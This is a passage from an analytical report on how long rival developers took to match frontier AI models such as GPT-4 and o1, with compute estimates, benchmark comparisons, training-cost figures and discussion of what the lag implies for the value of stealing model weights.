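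But computing power alone wasn't enough to match GPT-4. Mistral Large used about half as much compute as GPT-4 and scores 120.9 on the ECI, five points below GPT-4. Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published in September 2023, used nearly five times as much compute as Llama 2 but scores two points lower.

DeepSeek-V2 is harder still to explain by hardware. Researchers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

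training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A model's parameters are mostly its weights. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only a small part of the network. It uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which gives 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute and less than half of PaLM's.

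Google had already done a larger training run in April 2022 than the one DeepSeek used to match GPT-4 two years later. But in 2022 Google lacked DeepSeek's methods, some of which nobody had worked out yet. Hardware explains the lag in 2023, when the known way to reach GPT-4's level took about as much compute as GPT-4. By May 2024, that explanation largely no longer applied.

### Did secrecy hold them back?

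OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its size, architecture or training data. The dates can't directly test whether this secrecy slowed rivals, because OpenAI never ended it, so there is no point after which rivals should have sped up. Still, rivals matched GPT-4 without an official account of how it worked, using quite different designs. Llama 3.1 405B runs its whole network for every token, while DeepSeek-V2 runs less than a tenth of its network. At least one of them must have matched GPT-4 without copying its architecture.

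Secrecy may still have delayed rivals by some months, because they had to run their own experiments on data and training settings. It probably doesn't explain most of the year they took to match GPT-4, since OpenAI also kept the methods behind o1 secret, and rivals matched o1 in less than a third of the time.

### Did they start too late?

The remaining explanation is that most rivals didn't attempt a model of GPT-4's size until ChatGPT showed how valuable one might be. Inflection-2, the first of the five, came out a year after ChatGPT, and Claude 3 Opus came out 15 months after it. Five developers in three countries reached the same scale within four months, which suggests that something prompted them all to start at about the same time.

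A year is also a plausible time for matching GPT-4. Mistral was nine months old when it released Mistral Large, and had spent less than €20 million on training it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this would have paid for about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months. If a new company could reach half of GPT-4's compute that fast, Meta could presumably have done so earlier. Yet the model Meta released in July 2023 was still far smaller, and the one it released a year later used 47 times as much compute.

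ChatGPT may not have been the trigger, though. GPT-4 came out only three and a half months later, and release dates are too imprecise to separate the effects of the two. A late start also doesn't explain Google's delay very well. Google had trained PaLM before ChatGPT existed, and then took 20 months to announce a model on GPT-4's scale. It had the chips and the experience, so its priorities or trouble with the project seem more likely to have caused the delay.

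A late start, followed by months spent obtaining chips, seems the best explanation for why Meta and Mistral took so long to match GPT-4. If so, GPT-4's long lead was partly due to rivals' delay in starting. A laboratory already training its next large model has no such delay, so GPT-4's one-year lead is probably too long a baseline for a theft from a leading laboratory today.

### What "GPT-4-class" hides

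Developers and journalists began calling a model "GPT-4-class" once it had matched GPT-4 on some well-known test. When a rival matched GPT-4 depends heavily on the test. GPQA Diamond was too hard to distinguish the models of 2023. Claude 2 matched GPT-4 on it in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, with 35 per cent to GPT-4's 33, but guessing among the four possible answers to each question earns 25 per cent, and each score has a standard error of about three points.

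Rivals caught up on different dates when judged by users' preferences. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In late January 2024, a version of Google's Bard passed the original GPT-4 in those votes. Bard ran on a Gemini Pro model, and Gemini 1.0 Pro scores only 116.6 on the ECI, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bard could search the web, which doesn't help on exam-style benchmarks, and voters may also prefer a friendly or well-laid-out answer to a slightly more accurate one. Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 Turbo in late March, three weeks after Opus was released.

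The name "GPT-4" also covers several models. The June 2023 version scores 121.7 on the ECI, four points less than the March version. Even Claude Instant, a small and cheap Anthropic model from August 2023, comes within a point of the June version, which would shorten the lag to five months. That estimate is unreliable, because Claude Instant also scores higher than the larger Claude 2. Early scores are probably noisy, since Epoch AI needs only four benchmark results to place a model on the index.

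Cloutier and colleagues ran four tests from the period, covering school mathematics, short programming tasks, trivia and general knowledge, and scaled the scores so that the best result was 100. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. No open model roughly matched GPT-4o until December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 averaged 94.1. Calling Llama "GPT-4-class" in the summer of 2024 was accurate if it meant the GPT-4 of March 2023, but on these tests Llama fell short of the version OpenAI was then selling.

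The date when open-weight models caught up with GPT-4 varies by about three months depending on the test. Meta's Llama 3 70B overtook the original GPT-4 in Arena votes in April 2024, although its ECI score is only 119.3. That was enough for people who wanted a pleasant chatbot to run on their own machines, but anyone who needed GPT-4's skill at the WeirdML coding problems had to wait for Llama 3.1 405B in July.

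## How long did rivals take to reproduce o1's reasoning?

In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a language model gets much better at mathematics and programming when its developer trains it to work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of a model with similar scores, along with a paper on how it built the model. The lag ranges from six weeks to eight and a half months, depending on which version of OpenAI's model we count from and which tests we use. On one set of coding problems, open-weight models still trailed after eleven months.

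### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

Language models could already work through a problem in writing, known as a chain of thought, if a user asked them to. The new part of o1 was its training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which attempts that earn a reward become more likely. The model learned to split hard steps into easier ones, correct its own mistakes and change approach when it was stuck.

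o1's gains over GPT-4o were large on problems with a definite answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, GPT-4o solved 9 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. The early version that OpenAI released that day, o1-preview, solved 45 per cent, and an unfinished version of the full o1 solved 74 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, the three models scored 51, 73 and 77 per cent. On some language tasks, however, OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

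OpenAI also published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per question. Rivals could therefore see that the approach worked and that more computing power would improve the results further. They did not learn which algorithm OpenAI had used, which problems it had trained the model on, or how large the model was.

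OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users. It showed them a summary written by a model, and published the full reasoning for only a handful of problems. It gave several reasons, including "competitive advantage" and wanting to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training their models on o1's reasoning.

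### From o1-preview to R1

Moonshot announced k0-math, a mathematics model, in mid-November 2024. On 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview online and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. *Reasoning Revealed* gives DeepSeek's AIME scores as 52.5 per cent for R1-Lite and 44.6 per cent for o1-preview, and reports that R1-Lite led on three of six reasoning benchmarks. A commenter on the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* tried R1-Lite and found it as good as o1-preview on school competition mathematics but weaker elsewhere.

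Alibaba released the open-weight QwQ-32B-Preview in late November. OpenAI launched the full o1 on 5 December and updated it on 17 December, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December. DeepSeek released R1 and its weights on 20 January 2025. Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5 the same day and also claimed to have matched o1, but did not release the weights.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December version of o1, using OpenAI's published scores because its service is hard to reach from mainland China. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, compared with 79.2 for o1. They were also nearly level on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering test. R1 was behind o1 on GPQA Diamond (71.5 to 75.7) and far behind on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (30 to 47).

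In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, o1 beats R1 on six of the eleven benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both models' scores. But two of the eleven cover the same programming contests, scored once as a rating and once as a percentile. If those two are counted as one, each model wins five. Epoch still expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because developers tend to publish results that favor their own models.

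The day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert called it a true replication of o1 in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. But in August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues claimed that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, though good exam results don't show that a model can do a job.

### Six weeks, four months or eight and a half

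| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 days (about six weeks) | Similar scores in DeepSeek's comparison |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 days (2.3 months) | Competition mathematics |
| o1-preview | R1 | 130 days (4.3 months) | Passing the same scores on shared benchmarks |
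| o1-preview | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 258 days (8.5 months) | A composite score |
| o1-preview | No open-weight model yet | More than 11 months | WeirdML coding problems |

OpenAI's customers had the full o1 for six weeks before anyone could download a similar model. Lockwood's *DeepSeek R1* gives a shorter lag of one month, because it counts from the December update that DeepSeek used for its comparison. Neither figure is a good measure of how fast DeepSeek worked, since it had known about the approach since September. Both also understate the lead a thief could have gained. OpenAI already had a version of the full o1 in September, when it published that model's score of 74 per cent on AIME, and a thief who copied it then would have been at least 4.3 months ahead of R1.

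Of these figures, 4.3 months best shows how quickly a new method spreads, because it counts from the first public demonstration. However, it covers only the scores that R1 reached. On the WeirdML problems, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not catch up with OpenAI's. The May update, R1-0528, improved on R1 but still fell short of o1.

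Cloutier and colleagues find a lag of 8.5 months using an average score across several tests from the period, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions. R1 scored 12.1 points below OpenAI's model, and R1-0528 closed the gap four months later. This lag is relevant to a user who needs an open model to match OpenAI's across the whole mix of tests, not only in mathematics. The starting date is uncertain, though, because they call the target "o1" but count from the release of o1-preview. If the score they used belongs to the full o1, the lag from that model's launch is 5.7 months.

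### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in a preprint in January 2025 and, after peer review, in *Nature* that September (DeepSeek-AI Team, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Zvi passed on one reader's complaint that the preprint contained almost nothing about the tasks used for reinforcement learning. The *Nature* paper's supplement provides much of that missing information.

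DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained. It gathered about 80,000 problems whose answers a program could check: 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 17,000 in programming and 15,000 in logic. It left out mathematical proofs because a program couldn't easily check them.

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward r_i. In mathematics the reward is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm, which DeepSeek calls group relative policy optimization, then compares each answer with the others in its group:

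A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If one answer in a group of four is right, its A is about 1.7, and each wrong answer has an A of about −0.6. The older standard algorithm needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek's version doesn't use this second network, which saves memory and computing power.

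If all four answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems, and Epoch thinks building one is most of the difficulty.

The first result was R1-Zero, which scored 77.9 per cent on AIME although nobody had shown it examples of good reasoning in this stage. As training went on, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its answers. But R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in further steps:

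1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and its V3 model rewrite them in a readable style, and trained V3-Base on them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again and used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions.
3. It added 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks, trained V3-Base on all 800,000, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

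It also trained six smaller models on the 800,000 samples.

R1-Zero's score suggests that hiding o1's reasoning gave OpenAI only limited protection. Rivals couldn't copy the reasoning directly, but a rival with a strong base model and enough checkable problems could train its own model to reason similarly.

### Did DeepSeek use OpenAI's outputs?

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and DeepSeek denied that R1 depended on them. In the supplement to the R1 paper, the DeepSeek-AI Team says that V3-Base learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The team accepts that V3-Base may have gained knowledge from these answers indirectly, but says it did not add them on purpose.

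V3-Base can't have learned much about o1 from those web pages. The supplement gives the model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, so the answers must have come from older OpenAI models. Any direct copying of o1 would have had to happen later, in the stages where DeepSeek says it used its own models' solutions. Outsiders rely largely on DeepSeek's account of those stages.

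### What R1 cost

The often-repeated figure of less than $6 million for R1 is roughly right, but it covers only the final training runs. Pre-training V3 took about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which Epoch prices at $5.3 million, assuming they rent for $2 an hour. DeepSeek puts everything after that, from R1-Zero to the finished R1, at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate. Before DeepSeek published its figure, Epoch had estimated about $1 million for this part. Its estimate was too high mainly because it had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each step.

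The total, about $5.6 million, leaves out salaries, failed runs and experiments, including DeepSeek's trials of the method on a smaller model. Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more computing power on experiments than on final runs. If DeepSeek did the same, its computing bill alone came to well over $11 million. The $294,000 sometimes given as the cost of R1 would cover only the last stages of training, for someone who already had V3.

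Epoch estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, most of it from pre-training:

6 × 37 billion parameters used per token × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch estimates that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as DeepSeek's model, but calls the figure speculative. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that reinforcement learning added little compute. The tenfold difference is therefore mainly a guess about the two base models, and isn't evidence that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was ten times as efficient as OpenAI's.

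### Why o1's method spread faster than GPT-4's scale

DeepSeek took almost 14 months to match GPT-4, but 4.3 months to match o1-preview on the benchmarks where R1 passed o1-preview's scores. The most likely reason is that the new method needed little extra hardware. The stages after pre-training added less than 6 per cent to the chip hours used for V3. R1-Zero trained on 512 chips for about eight days, and the final R1 run took another four. A developer with a good base model could try the method, fail and try again within weeks, while a developer trying to match GPT-4 in 2023 had to find thousands of chips and run them for months.

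Ho has heard a rumour that Anthropic had its own version working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and he finds it plausible. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of that time turning a working method into a product, and the lag between releases greatly overstates how long the method stayed secret.

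But these are only two cases, and rivals were better prepared in 2024 than in 2023. Cloutier and colleagues say that by the middle of 2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time per question. DeepSeek also had to finish a strong base model, V3, before it could release R1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1-Lite had used a different, smaller base model. V3 came out in late December, less than four weeks before R1, so DeepSeek may already have had the method and been waiting for V3. A developer without a model like V3 would have needed much longer than four months.

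Ho doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models in that time. The leader can also copy the follower's methods, which was easy in this case because DeepSeek had published its recipe. Once that recipe was public, a thief would have gained little from stealing o1's basic method, though the weights may still have been valuable.

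### o3 was already there

OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, an open-weight model roughly matched o1, but OpenAI already had a better model in house. Someone who broke into OpenAI that month would have tried to steal o3, and R1 was no substitute for it. The first open-weight model to come near o3 was R1-0528, which *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* describes as approaching o3's performance without reaching it. R1-0528 came out six weeks after o3's release and more than five months after its announcement.

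## Does matching an old frontier model close the gap to the newest one?

Matching an old frontier model usually doesn't close the gap to the newest one. When DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in January 2025, OpenAI had already announced o3, and followers have mostly been in the same position since. They reach each level of ability some months after the leaders and at a lower cost, but by then the leaders have better models. A developer can therefore match one old model after another without getting any closer to the newest. The relevant measure for a theft, though, is how long rivals would take to match the stolen model.

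### What an old level costs

A fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year, because researchers find better algorithms and chips improve. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this for the cost of using a model. They worked out what it cost to run each model through a benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

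where t is time and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The coefficient β₂ shows how the price changes when the score stays the same. Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Gundlach and colleagues credit better algorithms with about a factor of three, counting better data and distillation as algorithms. The rest came from cheaper hardware and from competition between sellers.

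Other estimates differ greatly from this. Gundlach and colleagues cite one that prices fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year, but it was based on the price per token and so didn't account for newer models using more tokens. Even in their own data, the price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

A rival that wants to reproduce a model has to pay for training, and there is less evidence about that cost. Ord's estimate of a fourfold fall per year covers algorithms and chips together. Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V2 gives a second, cruder estimate. DeepSeek-V2 reached GPT-4's level with about a twentieth of the compute, 14 months after GPT-4's release and 21 months after its training ended. The compute needed therefore fell about 14-fold a year counting from the release, or sixfold counting from the end of training.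 But DeepSeek-V2 is a favourable example. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 two and a half months after DeepSeek-V2 did, with almost twice GPT-4's compute, so followers don't get the saving automatically.

For a model that cost $200 million to train, these rates give:

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (algorithms only, measured on use) | $67 million | $22 million |
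| 4-fold (Ord) | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| 6-fold (DeepSeek-V2, from the end of GPT-4's training) | $33 million | $5.6 million |
| 14-fold (DeepSeek-V2, from GPT-4's release) | $14 million | $1 million |

Only Ord's rate accounts for cheaper chips, and none of the figures includes salaries or failed experiments. Still, within two years far more companies can afford the final training run.

A model that matches an older frontier model is good enough for some purposes, including some cybercrime. GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber skills, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

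Meanwhile, staying at the frontier gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold a year because the models are larger and reason for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with higher spending per run.

### Two parallel lines

Suppose the leader's ECI score rises by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. The real pace has been similar: in Epoch AI's table, scores rose by 24 points in the 17 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. A follower that is 7.5 points behind and improves at the same speed has a lag of

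7.5 ÷ 1.25 = 6 months

A year later, the follower has gained 15 points and overtaken a series of older models, but it is still 7.5 points and six months behind the newest one.

Now suppose the leader jumps 5 points in a single day and then continues at its old pace. The gap is now 12.5 points, and the follower needs ten months instead of six to reach the leader's new level. But the backward-looking lag is still six months that day, because the leader reached the follower's current level six months earlier. The lag starts to grow only six months after the jump, when the follower passes the leader's pre-jump level, and it takes another four months to reach ten. Anyone relying on backward-looking figures would learn of the jump six months late. If the leader had stood still for four months after the jump, the lag would eventually have fallen back to six months.

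A rival that steals the leader's model just before the jump therefore gains up to six months, and one that steals it just after gains up to ten. Either way, the rival does not keep pace with the leader afterwards unless the stolen copy also speeds up the rival's own research.

Real followers advance in jumps too. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 on the ECI, passing a level that Google had reached four months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in September, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December all scored within a point of that score. By the end of the year, these models were still at a level Google had reached nine months earlier. The gap in points grew even faster, from about 5 in early November to almost 9 after Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th.

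Raschka's count shows the same effect over a shorter time. A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released and grows as time passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind 29 days later, on 3 December.

The time to match one model can also be much longer than the lag behind the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4, but Raschka puts it only 71 days behind the frontier at release, because it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 and no closed model had reached that score before May 2024.

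### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier and colleagues say it does. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and argue that each began when a leading laboratory jumped ahead with a new kind of model. They chose tests from each era and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model. In the reasoning era, matching o1 took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

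Three eras are little evidence for such a strong claim. Cloutier and colleagues say that in the first era, open models did not close the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. But on the ECI, Yi-34B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2023, after eight months. If the first era took eight months and the second 8.5, the catch-up time did not halve between them.

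The catch-up time for the latest era depends on which model is the target. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on the tests Cloutier and colleagues used, but they start the era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. If GPT-5.2 is the target, the time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third. GPT-5 had also reached the same ECI score as Opus 4.5 three and a half months earlier.

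Other measurements give every possible answer:

| Measurement | What it compares | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open models and the first closed model of each era | Shorter: 8.5 months, then 4.8 to 6 |
| Count over 17 benchmarks | Open models and every score level | Longer since January 2025 |
| yaroslavvb | Open models and closed models with the same Artificial Analysis score | Shorter: 9.8 months, then 2.2 to 3.4 |
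| Doubleword | The same two groups, averaged over 18 tests | Flat, just under 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average since 2023, between 4 and 14 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and American scores, in per cent | Smaller: 10–15 per cent, then 6 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the starting date. yaroslavvb's blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, when it equalled the nearly ten-month-old Claude 3 Opus. In the count over 17 benchmarks, the gap is narrowest a few weeks later, when DeepSeek's R1 passed scores that o1-preview had set 4.3 months before. The gap is therefore likely to appear to shrink if the trend starts with V3 and to grow if it starts with R1.

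Programming explains more of it. Doubleword's *Prediction* looks at each of the 18 tests separately and finds that open models went from 15 months behind on coding to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag grew moderately. Doubleword sells AI services, but its finding fits the other evidence. Cloutier and colleagues found the lag shrinking, and two of the four agent tests they chose are about software or the command line. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that he expects the coding gap to stay small because public code is plentiful and a program can check whether an answer works. He also suspects that the Artificial Analysis index doesn't represent the true frontier well, and warns that an average can hide one very bad result.

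Lags are longer on private tests, but that doesn't explain the conflict. In the count over 17 benchmarks, the lag has grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests. That count ends before Kimi K3, however, so it may miss a later recovery.

Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months is also poor evidence that the gap is steadily shrinking. The 14-month gap, the time it took for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, came at the very start of the series and was exceptionally long, which raises the seven-month average. Every leading model in that series since 2023 has been American.

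Percentage gaps in scores are the weakest evidence that followers are catching up. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and US models at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. But no model can score above 100 per cent, so two developers that both keep improving will end up with nearly equal scores, even if one reaches each score long after the other.

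Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove this for any measure with an upper limit. They compare a developer whose effective compute grows by a factor b each year with one whose compute grows by a smaller factor a. If P is the score that a given amount of compute buys and C₀ the compute both start with, then

P(bᵗ · C₀) − P(aᵗ · C₀) → 0 as the years t go by

A gap that nearly closes on a test capped at 100 per cent may remain on a measure with no upper limit. Suppose the leader scores 90 per cent and the follower 80, and later they score 99 and 98. The gap has shrunk from ten points to one, but the follower still makes twice as many mistakes as the leader. Those mistakes matter to anyone who needs a long chain of steps to succeed, as in an attack on a company network.

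ECI scores have no upper limit, but gaps measured at different times may not be comparable. In October 2025, Epoch AI described the average gap between open and closed models as 7 points, similar to the distance from o3 to GPT-5. In its table from the end of that year, those two models are only 3.2 points apart. The 8-point gap that Epoch reported later is therefore not necessarily wider than the earlier 7-point gap.

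The evidence is consistent with a lag that has stayed around half a year since 2024, though much shorter in coding and longer in some other skills. It doesn't support a forecast that the lag will soon reach zero.

### Seven weeks at the top

The Decoder reports that the top model on the ECI has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. That median doesn't measure how long rivals need to catch up, because some models are overtaken by their own maker's next model and others by a lab that was already close behind.

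The length of GPT-5's lead depends heavily on which models it is compared with. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150.0. Two months later, OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. The first rival to pass GPT-5 in Epoch's table was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, after 103 days. The first Chinese model to pass it in Epoch's later data was Kimi K2.6, after more than eight months.

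Seven weeks is also about how often the leading companies release a new model. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from either OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the GPT-4 era. More frequent, smaller releases shorten each model's time at the top even if rivals catch up no faster. Seven weeks is far too short a baseline for a thief outside the leading laboratories.

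### Does a shortage of computing power keep followers behind?

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, and at Epoch AI he expresses the same doubt about followers' other ways of saving compute. Each method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

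Ho thinks leaders are more likely than followers to invent better methods, although a shortage of chips gives followers a reason to try. Testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Some methods also save more compute at a larger scale, which favours whoever can train the larger model. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, but Ho guesses that it reduces the compute they need only several-fold.

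ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an attempt to turn the shortage into months. The American think tank IFP estimates that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The conversion is simple if effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows at a steady rate. With R for the leader's advantage and g for the yearly growth factor,

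lead in months = 12 · ln R ÷ ln g

IFP's two figures are consistent if g is about 13. At that rate, a tenfold advantage gives an 11-month lead, and each doubling adds a little over three months. A constant shortage of chips therefore produces a constant lag, which is roughly what the ECI shows. A constant lag would also explain how followers can keep matching old models without closing the gap.

IFP estimates that distillation saves rivals about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead. That leaves 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average of seven and equal to the lag in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This match is weak evidence for IFP's figures, because a ten-month lead and a 3.5-month saving would also leave 6.5. ChinaTalk estimates that the real lead is about two months longer than the gap between releases, because American labs wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models.

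The best evidence against Ho comes from companies that have plenty of compute and still trail. In Epoch's table, Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, has nearly 90 times the training compute of R1, yet the two models have almost the same ECI score. R1 benefited from reasoning training, though, and Ho calls Grok 3 inefficient for its size. In July 2026, Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* ranked Moonshot third in the world for peak performance, ahead of xAI, Meta and Google. Amazon, the largest cloud company, published its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka puts it 175 days behind the frontier, about three times Moonshot's lag at its last release.

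So a well-run follower can overtake a company that wastes a large advantage in compute, but this doesn't show that a follower can take the lead from a laboratory that has ten times the compute and uses it well. Even in July, Moonshot ranked behind OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies Ho's argument is about. Ho admits that his evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could overturn his argument.

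Electricity won't make up for the missing chips either. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn that power into computing. Ho doesn't expect the gap to narrow much for two or three years, and quotes the head of Z.ai as saying it may be widening.

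### From Kimi K3 to December 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a vote on web design and ranked above Opus 4.8 in a vote on text. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited both results when it declared the commanding American lead gone. But in a British and American cyber assessment a week later, K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

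In the autumn, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, another near-match. Willison reported at the launch that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, 3 fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 but more than Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. In April, the best open models had trailed by 6 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

By 27 November, the gap was 18 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and K3.1 Pro 47. K3.1 Pro hadn't got worse, but Artificial Analysis had revised its index and added tests, including one for made-up answers, on which Chinese models do less well. Fable 5.2 also needed its most expensive setting to reach 65. One setting down, it scored 62, level with its closest competitors, as Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That still puts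 the best American models 15 points ahead of K3.1 Pro, but these figures don't show how much of the change since October is real.

Raschka avoids this problem by using a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 scored 368 on it and K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. Doubleword had predicted in its title that there would be a frontier open-weight model on that day.

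The forward-looking lag is probably longer than 93 days. Fable 5 reached Ergo's score of 323 in June, so the frontier rose by at most 45 points in the following 177 days. If Moonshot improves at that pace, it will need about four months to gain the 31 points it still lacks.

Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall further behind, by up to nine months. The United States has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. American developers have also made distillation harder. Nobody has measured a nine-month lag on a general index yet, and the next Chinese releases will show whether the chip rules are causing one.

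## How fast did rivals catch up in image, video and protein-structure models?

Closed rivals came close to new image and video models within one to five months, and open-weight rivals within four to ten. Rivals to protein-structure models took four to seven months, though the slowest still performed well below the model it was meant to match. These lags are similar to those for language models since 2024. The protein comparisons are the most informative because researchers can check a predicted structure against a measured one. Most claims about image and video models rest on people's preferences, since their output has no measured answer to check against.

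### Images: the method came before the product

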